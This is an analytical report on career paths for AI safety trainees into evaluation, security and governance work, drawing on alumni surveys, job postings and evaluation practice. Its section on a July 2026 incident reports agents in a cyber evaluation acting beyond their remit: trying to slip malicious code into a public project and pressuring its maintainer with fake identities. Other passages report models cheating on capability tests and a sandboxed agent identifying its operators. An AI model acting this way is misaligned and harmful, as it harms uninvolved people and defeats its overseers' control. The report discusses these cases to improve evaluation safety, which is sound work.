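Economists call the underlying idea comparative advantage. Two people dividing work achieve the most when each takes the job where they do best relative to the alternative. Suppose a trainee would do 10 units of good in alignment and 6 in security, while a security engineer would do 2 in alignment and 5 in security. The trainee is better at both jobs, but the pair does 15 units of good with the trainee in alignment and the engineer in security, and only 8 the other way round.

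This is a good reason for a trainee with an alignment offer to take it. Without that offer, the value of taking a security post depends partly on who else applies. If an engineer also wants the post, hiring the trainee instead adds one unit, and the total effect also depends on what each would otherwise do. If no engineer applies, the trainee adds all six units, minus whatever good she would have done elsewhere. So the advice to leave security to professionals assumes that professionals will apply.

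The trainee may well be a worse candidate for security work than the engineer. A competent employer would then hire the engineer, and the trainee's application would do little harm. But 80,000 Hours reports that most AI safety leaders have little hands-on security experience. Some might choose a familiar MATS graduate over a better engineer whose skills they can't judge, which would leave the organisation less secure.

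Advisers disagree about how often individuals should reason from comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* concludes that it matters when people coordinate closely to fill a limited number of posts, and that otherwise they should do whatever has the most impact at the margin. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that such cases are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps. Programme directors and funders can coordinate to some extent, by recruiting security engineers instead of retraining interpretability researchers, but a single trainee can't decide what the security profession does.

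Experienced people also have trouble getting into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy and law, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. The sample is small and not specific to security, but it suggests that experienced professionals won't necessarily fill these posts if trainees don't take them.

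Some jobs that improve security don't require a specialist. *We need non cybersecurity people too* argues that security has to be part of all of an organisation's systems, including the cloud systems used for evaluations, and that capable technologists without a security background make a large difference. This argument applies better to a trainee who was a software engineer before MATS than to one whose experience is mainly in research, because the people it describes are already experienced in technology.

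### Four questions of fact

Two people could agree about all these arguments and still give the same trainee opposite advice, because they are assuming different things about the jobs. Their disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. How many posts are open to trainees? A shortage of experienced security engineers doesn't imply a shortage of juniors, and valuable work is no help to someone whom nobody will hire to do it.
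2. How far do the skills transfer? If a trainee needs a few months to become useful, waiting for a professional makes little sense. If it takes years, the professional will usually be the better choice.
3. How much can the employer change? An evaluator whose findings a developer can ignore has much less leverage than one whose findings can delay a release.
4. How much difference does one more person make? A small team that can't fill a post may gain a great deal from a new recruit, but a team with a strong second choice may not.

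## Where trainees have gone and how many posts there are

Programmes that train alignment researchers typically report that around 80% of their alumni go on to work in AI safety, yet job listings in the field include hardly any posts for beginners. Both may be accurate, since they count different people and jobs. Neither shows how many trainees without an alignment offer found work in evaluation, security, chip governance or government, which is the number a trainee in that position most needs.

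### What alumni are doing

MATS's figure of 80% for safety and security together dates from the applications for its summer 2026 round, when it had trained 446 fellows. By September 2026 it had had 631 participants, and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gave the share as 75%. The share may have fallen because jobs had become harder to find, or only because the newest alumni had had less time to look.

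Other programmes publish similar figures. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reports that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort are in full-time AI safety roles. The employers they list include METR, Apollo Research, AISI, CAISI and the EU office that enforces the AI Act, so some trainees do reach evaluators and governments. However, these figures come from recruitment pages and don't show how many trainees went to each employer.

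MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, equal to about 28% of the 446 fellows. Alumni who have done well are more likely to respond, and *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which draws on the survey, recommends treating the results as an upper bound. Of the 106 respondents MATS could match to a particular round, nearly a third came from the two latest rounds, so some had had little time to look for work.

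The survey's results also contradict each other. In the table of outcomes, 83–100% of respondents from each round work at an AI safety organisation and 50–100% work at a frontier developer. Weighted by the size of each round, the averages are about 95% and 81%, so most people must appear in both columns. But the written takeaways on the same page give the share at AI safety nonprofits and companies as "50–80%+". The 81% figure is especially hard to believe, and seems more likely to result from misclassified employers than to be accurate.

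The responses and the takeaways also conflict over what helped alumni most. Respondents named improved research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The takeaways conclude that connections and CVs "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats this claim. It holds only if CVs, connections and references count as one category, with 75 mentions against 32 for skills. But that compares three possible answers with one, and some respondents gave more than one answer.

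A manager who hires security engineers may give little weight to a reference from an interpretability researcher, but a trainee who moves into security could still benefit from having become a better programmer.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay went through by hand 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, so the results don't depend on alumni answering a survey. MATS accounted for 218 of the profiles and GovAI, which trains governance researchers, for 118. The sample therefore includes many people who never trained in technical alignment, and it misses anyone who didn't list their fellowship on LinkedIn.

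About 80% appeared to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay made this estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and judging by eye what counted as AI safety, and calls it directional. It matches MATS's figure, but this is weak confirmation because a third of the profiles came from MATS and neither figure uses a strict definition of AI safety work.

Clay's counts of repeat fellowships are more reliable. Of the fellows, 72 (11.1%) later took another fellowship. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, another research fellowship. These people may well be counted as working in AI safety, although they are still training. One commenter did not think repeat fellowships were very wasteful, since some people may need six months of funding and mentorship, rather than three, to change career.

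Another commenter, worried about people speeding up AI development, asked how many fellows now worked at frontier developers and in which roles. Clay estimated that about 30 (4.5%) worked there outside the safety teams. But the 30 could include engineers who protect model weights, since a company's security team is not always part of its safety team.

ARENA runs a five-week course in machine-learning skills for safety work, and its figures show why trainees' starting points matter. On the last day of its June 2026 round, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, all offered before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through the course. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one was heading for work that combines AI safety with biosecurity. Nobody had yet got a job through the course, although ARENA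 calls these outcomes "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool". The last day was too early to expect such jobs, and a follow-up a year later would be much more informative.

### Who chose these jobs and who settled for them

None of these sources separates people who chose one of the four kinds of work from people who took it because they couldn't get a research post. For example, an alumnus at METR may have turned down an alignment team or been rejected by several.

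Many trainees who took these jobs probably did choose this kind of work. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS estimated that the programme then running was roughly 27% evaluations, 10% governance and 9% security. Nearly half of MATS was therefore training people in subjects close to these jobs. A post at Apollo is the obvious next step for a fellow who has spent three months designing evaluations.

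Individual careers are also hard to classify. MATS's site features Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and Jay Bailey. After the programme, Feuillade-Montixi tested GPT-4 before its release as a contractor for METR, then founded companies. Bailey worked on evaluations at AISI, has since left, and now wants to contribute to technical safety work on misaligned AI. He may have used the AISI job as a route back to research, or may have come to prefer research only after trying evaluation. Depending on the year, a survey would have recorded him as a government evaluator or as someone looking for a new role. MATS chose these people to advertise the programme, so their careers are probably better than average.

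A MATS review of its spring 2024 extension comes closest to comparing what fellows hoped to do with what they did. Most fellows wanted to join a frontier developer, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. By December 2024, 22% were doing a PhD and 17% had not found work. Others had joined technical safety organisations.

The review covered one group of fellows, and developers have hired a great deal since. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. Still, if MATS had reported only the share of these fellows working in AI safety, readers would not have learned that most did not get the job they wanted.

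### What employers advertise

The largest dataset on posts covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis of these postings as evidence of demand for security skills. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills it calls for, often two or three, and the analysis counted these tags by type of employer.

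At six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 314 of 645 job postings (48.7%) called for information security, more than called for software engineering or research. Most of this demand is for people who already have security or engineering skills. Of the 314 security postings, 129 were also tagged as software engineering and only 52 as research. A trainee who was a software engineer before MATS would fit many more of these postings than one who came from a physics PhD.

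AISI placed 215 of the 386 public-sector job postings, and it asked for a different mix of skills than other public bodies did.

| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% | 39% |
| AISI | 215 | 54% | 39% | 33% |
| Other public bodies | 171 | 40% | 75% | 12% |

Outside AISI, only 20 public-sector postings in three years called for software engineering. A trainee who wants to do technical work in government therefore depends mostly on AISI, and a hiring freeze there would remove most of the advertised options. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that some government posts also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a policy or law degree. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the US, so many of them may be unable to apply for American government jobs.

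Postings are an imperfect measure of jobs. An employer may advertise one vacancy twice, hire several people through one advert, or fill a post without advertising. 80,000 Hours also lists only jobs that it believes can do a lot of good, and the skill tags don't show how much experience an employer wants.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that the organisation's job board listed fewer jobs for beginners and for very senior people than for those in between. The board probably understates demand for senior people, because employers often told 80,000 Hours that they wanted people with decades of experience but may not advertise such roles. 80,000 Hours advised beginners to build career capital elsewhere before applying for most of the jobs listed.

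AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found an even wider gap between beginner and senior openings. It took openings directly from employers' hiring systems, so its figures don't depend on what a job board chooses to list. On 17 June 2026, eight AI safety organisations had 69 openings in total. About four of these (6%) were open to beginners, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Anthropic's listings, which the site analysed separately because most of them aren't for safety work, had a similar share of beginner posts.

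The 6% depends heavily on how the site classified jobs. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026), an opening counted as suitable for beginners if its title contained a word such as "intern", "junior" or "fellow", or if the advert asked for no more than two years' experience. Titles with words such as "senior", "lead" or "manager" counted as senior. A job titled just "Research Engineer" went into neither group unless the advert stated a requirement that low, and about half of all openings were left unclassified in this way.

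Some of those employers might well hire a strong MATS graduate, so 6% probably understates the share of openings a trainee could realistically win. But a post with "fellow" in the title may be another temporary programme. Only 11 adverts named a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four.

The sample also covers the four kinds of work unevenly. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) lists 24 openings at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and 15 at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Three organisations that test models had 21 openings in total, with 12 at Apollo, six at AISI and three at METR. The sample includes no organisations that specialise in AI security or chip governance. The count predates the White House accord on outside auditors, which may create more evaluation jobs.

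### Why graduates can't simply be divided by openings

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates, from its author's unpublished research, that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The largest round MATS has run had 120 fellows and ARENA's June round had 26, so most of the total must come from other programmes. The same review gives a rough guess of several hundred graduates a year from governance and policy programmes.

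These numbers are large for a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. A commenter thought this was probably a significant underestimate because it left out dozens of organisations. Even if the true figure were twice as high, the programmes would produce about as many graduates in one year as the field employed.

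The counts of graduates and posts aren't comparable, so they don't give a reliable estimate of how many graduates compete for each post. Dividing 2,000 graduates by the four or so beginner openings of June 2026 gives about 500 per post, while dividing by the average of about 1,200 postings a year on 80,000 Hours' board gives fewer than two.

The June count covers openings on a single day, while the graduates arrive over a year during which many other posts open and close. The job board covers whole years, but it includes senior posts that few trainees could get and operations posts that few would want. Both counts miss jobs that employers fill privately and jobs that trainees create. Trainees may create many jobs, since MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

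The number of graduates is also a poor guide to the number of people looking for work. A person who finishes two programmes in a year may count twice, and in Clay's sample 21.5% had done more than one fellowship at some point. Many graduates aren't looking for a job. When ARENA's June round began, eight participants were doctoral students and another eight already had AI safety work or a fellowship. About 20% of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree yet, according to Kidd, and some of them will go back to university.

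Trainees also compete with people who never attended a programme, such as experienced security engineers and civil servants. A correct ratio of applicants to posts would include them and leave out graduates who aren't applying. Based on the available figures, trainees probably outnumber the beginner posts in AI safety, perhaps by a lot, but the figures can't show whether a trainee's chances are better in security or evaluation than in alignment research.

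### What hiring managers told MATS

Interviews with employers can explain what the adverts leave out. MATS held 23 in late 2025, choosing organisations from several parts of the field, including frontier developers, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. John Teichman conducted every interview, analysed the answers and wrote the report. The interviews are therefore consistent with one another, but the findings rest on one person's impressions, without counts of how many managers held each view. Most of the interviews concerned technical AI safety, so the findings on governance are less certain.

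In a podcast interview, Kidd gave figures for the shortage of supervisors that these managers described. He said that managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people under them, and that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A team with that many people per manager will ask whether a new hire is worth the extra management and can soon manage others. He thinks this is why many people who retrain for AI safety can't find a job.

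BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reached a similar conclusion from conversations that also covered policy and communications. Managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running". BlueDot runs courses in AI safety, and it may have spoken to some of the same employers as MATS. But its findings suggest that the shortage of supervision extends beyond alignment research, so a trainee may not avoid it just by applying for a policy post.

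Employers who are short of supervisors rely on references from people they know, and one complained to MATS that "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS's records support these employers' distrust of paper applications. In three recent rounds, what MATS knew about fellows when they applied explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test were almost unrelated to those ratings. Everyone in the comparison had already passed a tough selection, which makes any test look less useful than it is, but employers choosing among MATS graduates are also choosing from this selected group.

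Some organisations suggested replacing three-month projects with four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, although the candidates would produce less research. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as independence and speed. Either change might help trainees whose mentors the employer doesn't know, which is likely to be a common problem for those who change field.

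The managers expected automation to change which trainees they hire. Technical teams now mostly want what MATS calls iterators, researchers who run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, and programmes such as MATS train many people for this role. But some teams at frontier developers said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own.

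More than half of the technical organisations expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. Demand was also growing for people who manage projects and turn technical findings into action, especially in governance. If those expectations are right, a trainee who waits a year and reapplies for the same junior research post may have a lower chance of getting it than today.

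MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring needs has held up. When a reader asked, the reply was that the main categories still seemed sound but the emphasis was shifting, with a suggestion to look again in two years.

### What data would settle the question

A programme could answer much of this with a short questionnaire. On the last day, it would ask every fellow which job they wanted most and which others they would accept. After six months, a year and two years, it would ask where they had applied, which offers they had received and what they were doing. It would also have to follow up with people who didn't reply, because they probably had more trouble finding work. The programme could then easily distinguish fellows who took a security job after failing to get an alignment offer from those who had wanted security from the start.

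MATS already has much of the data it would need. Its selection analysis links applications to mentors' ratings and later publications over several rounds, so it would only need to be extended modestly to include job preferences and rejections. Other programmes would need to use the same job categories to make it possible to tell whether MATS's results were typical.

The remaining data would have to come from employers, who could publish how many applicants for each junior post were good enough to hire, how many of those came from training programmes, and how long the post stayed open. Job boards don't show whether a post had 30 suitable applicants or stood empty for six months. Information on governance is especially scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost nothing public on what governance organisations need, and it also calls for a reliable count of everyone working full-time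 on AI safety in 2026.

Some of the work could start with Clay's raw dataset, which Clay offers to people who explain how they plan to use it. Clay suggests checking how many alumni remain in AI safety one, two and three years after their fellowship. Clay is also looking for collaborators on the harder problem of estimating how many would have entered the field without a fellowship.

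## How far research training prepares people for evaluation work

Evaluation is probably the closest of the four kinds of work to what trainees already do. If Kidd's estimate is right, about a quarter of the trainees in one MATS round spent the programme on it. But testing a model that a company is about to release differs from running an experiment for a paper, because the release date sets the deadline and colleagues have to be able to rerun the software on the next model. Mistakes can also mislead a government or, as AISI found in July 2026, affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

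The differences are easiest to see by following one evaluation from start to finish, such as a test of whether a new model could break into a company's computer network.

### Designing the test

The evaluator first has to decide which danger to test. That could depend on who is using the model, what access they start with, how long they have and how well the company defends itself. Security engineers call this threat modelling. Trainees have practised something similar, because they spend the first weeks of a project narrowing a question. But as evaluators they can't switch to a danger that is easier to measure, the way they could drop a research question that proved too hard.

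Subject knowledge also matters. AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert lists turning abstract ideas about loss of control into testable hypotheses as a possible duty. A fellow who has studied deception or sabotage would start with an advantage there, but would need help from someone who knows how attackers work when evaluating network break-ins.

Evaluators next need tasks that stand in for the danger. These tasks must be hard, solvable and correctly scored. METR recruits contractors as *Task Development Engineers* to write difficult new tasks and check that existing ones are solvable and properly specified. Trainees who have built a benchmark have already done much of this work, but mistakes matter more in an evaluation because a broken task can hide a danger.

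A model can also pass a task without having the ability the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone has to read the transcripts to catch this, and trainees who study how models behave are used to that work.

Trainees are likely to have the least experience with the test environment. AISI explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that evaluators run a model's actions inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its access to other systems. Testing whether a model can break into a network also requires a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. AISI's Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team lists building ranges as part of the daily work in an *Expression of Interest* notice. The example projects in AISI's *Cybersecurity Engineer* advert include making the ranges more realistic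 by adding simulated users and defensive monitoring.

Most research projects can use a sandbox built by someone else, so a trainee may never have had to consider what information one could leak. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an AI agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

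Small details can also matter. Irregular, which tests models for developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the name it gave a fictional company in one test turned out to match a real internet domain.

### Eliciting ability and setting a baseline

Research training is likely to help most with elicitation. Many trainees on empirical projects have spent months changing prompts, giving models tools or fine-tuning them, and have learned to notice when a model fails for a trivial reason. They may be less used to thinking about how much computing an agent can use on a task. Standard evaluations cap this amount, and in mid-2026 AISI found that raising the cap changed both the agents' measured ability and the apparent speed of AI progress.

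Deciding when to stop testing is the unfamiliar part of evaluation work for people trained in research. A researcher can usually stop once an effect is clear, but an evaluator is looking for the most a model can do and can't be sure of having found it. The evaluator therefore has to record what the team tried and what resources it used, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

A success rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A 30% success rate is alarming if professionals manage 10%, but much less so if they manage 90%. To set a human baseline, evaluators recruit people with the right skills and give them the same tasks under similar conditions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks, and sorts cyber tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert.

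Finding and paying suitable professionals takes time, and the results depend on how motivated they are and how long they get. A trainee from psychology or medicine may have run studies with human participants, but one who has spent a year studying the internals of models probably hasn't.

### What forty trials can show

Suppose the model tries 40 different break-in tasks once each and succeeds in 12 of them, or 30%. If the trials are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in this estimate) is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 16% to 44%.

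The evaluator then gives the model better tools and a better prompt, and it succeeds in 22 of 40 trials, or 55%, with an interval of roughly 40 to 70%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the improvement is unlikely to be pure luck, because the 95% interval for the 25-point difference runs from about 4 to 46 points.

If the evaluator had kept the original set-up and run ten times as many trials, with 120 successes in 400, the interval would have shrunk to about 26 to 34%. The result would have looked much more trustworthy but been more misleading about what the model can do, because the interval would have clearly excluded 55%. Extra trials reduce random error but not the error caused by a poor set-up.

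This could easily change a decision. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeded at half the tasks, it would have released the model without them based on the larger, more precise test.

Elicitation can introduce its own error, however. Suppose an evaluator tries ten set-ups, each with a true success rate of 30%, and runs each one 40 times. By luck alone, the best of the ten would score about 41% on average. The evaluator should therefore choose a set-up on one group of tasks and measure its success on another. Trainees who have trained models will recognise this precaution, since they keep test data separate from training data for the same reason.

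The calculations also assume 40 independent trials, but evaluators often have fewer than 40 tasks. They might run eight tasks five times each and get the same 12 successes. Perhaps the model solved two tasks every time, solved a third in two of its five attempts, and always failed the other five. On the seven tasks where the result never changed, the four repeat attempts added almost no information.

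If the evaluator wants to know about break-ins in general, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 40. The calculation should start from the eight task scores (100%, 100%, 40% and five zeros), which vary so much that the standard error of their average is about 16 points instead of 7. The 95% interval extends from about zero to above 60%. Running each task 50 times would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which tasks the evaluator chose. Writing more tasks would help, but it is slower and more expensive. The repeated runs would be useful if those eight tasks were the only ones that mattered.

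AISI has built software for both problems. HiBayES models the layers in evaluation data, such as runs within tasks. Another tool, optstop, continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise enough. A trainee with a background in physics or statistics could probably learn to use these tools quickly. Others may never have encountered these problems, since mathematics of any kind makes up only about 7% of the selection score on MATS's empirical track.

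### Reporting to someone who must decide

Trainees write papers and present their results at a symposium, mostly to other researchers. An official or a company executive is less interested in the method than in whether to act. In the example, a useful report would explain that the model succeeded at just over half the tasks with the best set-up the team found, that a skilled attacker might get more out of it, and that 40 tasks can't cover every kind of network. It would also give the professionals' success rate. A report that led with the first result of 30% would mislead readers about the danger, even though the figure is accurate.

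Evaluation work also moves at a different pace from research training. METR wants its evaluators to find the small part of the work that gives most of the answer. It admits that it doesn't yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed needed for a fixed role in regulation. It therefore needs people who can repeat good tests quickly, perhaps more than people who can invent new ones.

### What AISI, METR and Apollo ask for

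The employers' requirements broadly match this picture. The table compares three evaluation jobs advertised in 2026: the AISI alignment post, METR's evaluation execution post, and Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer* post. METR's hiring steps come from its *Careers* page, which describes its usual process rather than the process for a particular job.

| Employer | Main skills required | Experience required | Tests |
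|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Research on frontier models; machine learning; code "beyond just research code" | One substantial project and at least a year of professional Python | Research interview and technical assessment |
| METR | Software engineering; speed; attention to detail | No minimum given | Code screen, take-home tests, interviews and a trial of about two days |
| Apollo | Python engineering; improving workflows; data analysis; writing; skilled use of AI | No industry experience or formal background | Take-home test of about 2.5 hours and three technical interviews |

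AISI, METR and Apollo all want good software engineers, but they give research different weight. AISI requires a completed project in AI safety, security or alignment that involved substantial engineering and experiments on frontier models. An empirical MATS project could meet that requirement almost exactly, but a theoretical one would not. METR treats research judgement as a bonus. Apollo puts software engineering first and ideally wants candidates who have maintained Python code that other people rely on.

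Requirements also vary within each organisation. Earlier in 2026, METR advertised a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* job for people who notice subtle flaws in methods and can turn a confusing question into a useful framework. It didn't expect narrowly focused researchers to do much software engineering. That job would suit many trainees better than the evaluation post, but METR has since concentrated on hiring for the evaluation post.

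Apollo's adverts have changed in a similar way. In October 2025 it advertised for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* to work on safety evaluations, the science of scheming (when a model hides its aims from its overseers) and control. A month later it advertised separately for an *Evaluations Engineer* to run and automate pre-release tests. Its 2026 post has a researcher's title, but the work is close to the engineer's.

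Some technical posts require more experience than most trainees have. METR asked for at least eight years' experience from the engineer who would run its cloud systems for evaluations. In 2025 it wanted seven years of software development, or equivalent expertise, for a Senior Software Engineer on its evaluation platform. A trainee who had a long software career before MATS might qualify, but the programme would have contributed little of that experience.

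The tests help trainees who lack the usual credentials. METR evaluated candidates "primarily through work tests", and Apollo bases its technical interviews on tasks from the job instead of general coding puzzles. Apollo suggests preparing by building evaluations of AI agents in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework. Trainees can do that without an employer, so unfamiliar tools are unlikely to hold them back for long.

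In late November 2026, AISI stated on its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* page that it had no open technical roles, although the page listed one engineering post in workplace technology. AISI's alignment post had closed in March.

### The July 2026 incident

Evaluators also have to stop a test from harming people outside it. AISI failed to do this in July 2026, when it ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

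The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. It had also turned off some of the developers' safety filters. It did both to find out what the models could do at their best, and both choices were common in the field. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also relied on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

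Task design also contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its instructions. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

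AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several of its teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. Most evaluations could then resume, about two months after the incident.

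An organisation that runs tests like these therefore needs security engineers who help design them. AISI had already advertised a security engineering job that included checking new evaluation pipelines for weaknesses, and applications closed nine days before the incident came to light. It was willing to hire a strong software engineer and teach them security on the job, so a trainee with that background could have applied.

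METR has recently advertised jobs with stricter requirements. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* would join investigations inside frontier developers, and must already have investigated severe security incidents from beginning to end. The salary starts at about $402,000, compared with $286,000 for the evaluation execution role, which suggests such people are hard to find. The cloud permissions, identity and monitoring systems listed in METR's *Security Engineer* advert would also be new to many researchers.

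The access controls and monitoring in the incident were engineering problems, but the decision to trust the agents with internet access was a judgement about how models behave. Evaluators therefore don't all need to become security engineers. AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its remit. Trainees who have worked on AI control already start from that assumption, so they could have helped AISI decide whether to allow internet access, though someone else would have had to build the controls.

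### How much carries over

A trainee from an empirical project who writes good software could probably be useful in an evaluation team within weeks. They can draw on their research experience to design experiments, elicit model capabilities, read transcripts and write up results. They would have to learn some statistics for repeated tasks, how to set human baselines and how to write reports for officials, but an experienced colleague could teach them these on the job. However, employers often want years of experience in building secure environments and maintaining large systems, and a three-month research project provides little of it.

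The trainee's earlier career may therefore matter as much as the programme. A software engineer who completed MATS would fit all three jobs in the table, while someone who went straight from a mathematics degree to a theoretical MATS project might fit none of them.

This judgement rests mostly on job adverts, which describe the person an employer hopes to find. METR, AISI and Apollo all set work tests, so they could check the judgement by comparing how alignment trainees, software engineers and security specialists score on the same test, with graders who don't know the candidates' backgrounds. Separate marks for elicitation, debugging, statistical analysis, writing and spotting security flaws would be more informative than one total, since a trainee might do very well at elicitation and badly at spotting security flaws.

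Comparing trainees with software engineers would require a fairly large number of candidates. If 22 of 40 trainees and 12 of 40 software engineers passed, the true gap in pass rates could be anywhere from about 4 to 46 percentage points. A single hiring round may not have 40 candidates from each background, but employers could pool several rounds or agree on a shared test.

High scores among trainees wouldn't prove that the training had prepared them, because MATS accepts only about one applicant in twenty and its fellows may already have been unusually able. A programme could give the same kind of test to fellows and to applicants who narrowly missed a place, on the first and last days of the programme. If fellows improved much more than those applicants over the three months, the difference could be attributed to the training.

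Work tests last hours or days, but some of the most important qualities take longer to show. An employer could ask managers to rate new evaluators after six months, using the same questions whatever their background, and record how often colleagues had to fix the evaluations each person built. This would show whether trainees who do well on a short elicitation exercise also build evaluations that other people can safely run.

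## How far research training prepares people for AI security

A trainee who takes a job in AI security may find it much like their old research or almost nothing like it, because the field covers three kinds of work. Some people protect model weights and data centres from intruders and dishonest insiders. Others protect the model from people who try to plant hidden behaviour in it or get it to ignore its safeguards. A third group tests how much a model's cyber abilities could help an attacker.

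### Protecting weights and data centres

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and proposes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from frontier developers and governments.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Examples of added measures |
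|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storing weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
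| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Very little of this is machine learning. RAND's summary lists roughly 160 measures across the five levels, and only seven, such as training a model to withstand hostile inputs, come under "AI model resilience". Most of the others concern networks, hardware, buildings and staff.

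A count like this treats a door lock and a research programme as equal, but RAND's requirements for security teams support the same conclusion. From SL3 upwards, a team needs direct experience of advanced persistent threats, well-resourced attackers who can stay hidden in a system for years. At SL4 it also needs people who can find unknown software flaws and who have dealt with intelligence agencies. A research fellowship provides none of this experience, and many security engineers don't have it either.

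In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. About 100 people contribute to the technical work, mainly developers' security engineers, government specialists and staff from data centre companies.

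Research experience would still help with some of these problems. Under the draft standard, any work that needs direct access to the weights, including interpretability, would happen in isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed code. Someone who has done interpretability research could tell the designers which tools researchers can't work without and which restrictions researchers would be tempted to bypass. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the trade-off between security and access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

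Developers also need to protect their research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that, unlike model weights, these methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. A former researcher can probably judge better than a network engineer which results would be most useful to a rival.

A trainee can bring programming skills and an understanding of how researchers use models, but will usually lack expertise in network security, hardware, cryptography and incident response, which make up most of the work. The gap is smaller for former software engineers. AISI, for example, was prepared to teach them security on the job.

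### Protecting models from tampering and misuse

People who defend the model itself need to understand how models learn and fail. They look for training data that someone has altered to change a model's behaviour, build classifiers to catch harmful requests, and test whether safeguards withstand determined users. They must be able to train models, design experiments and measure rare failures. An empirical alignment project teaches most of these skills.

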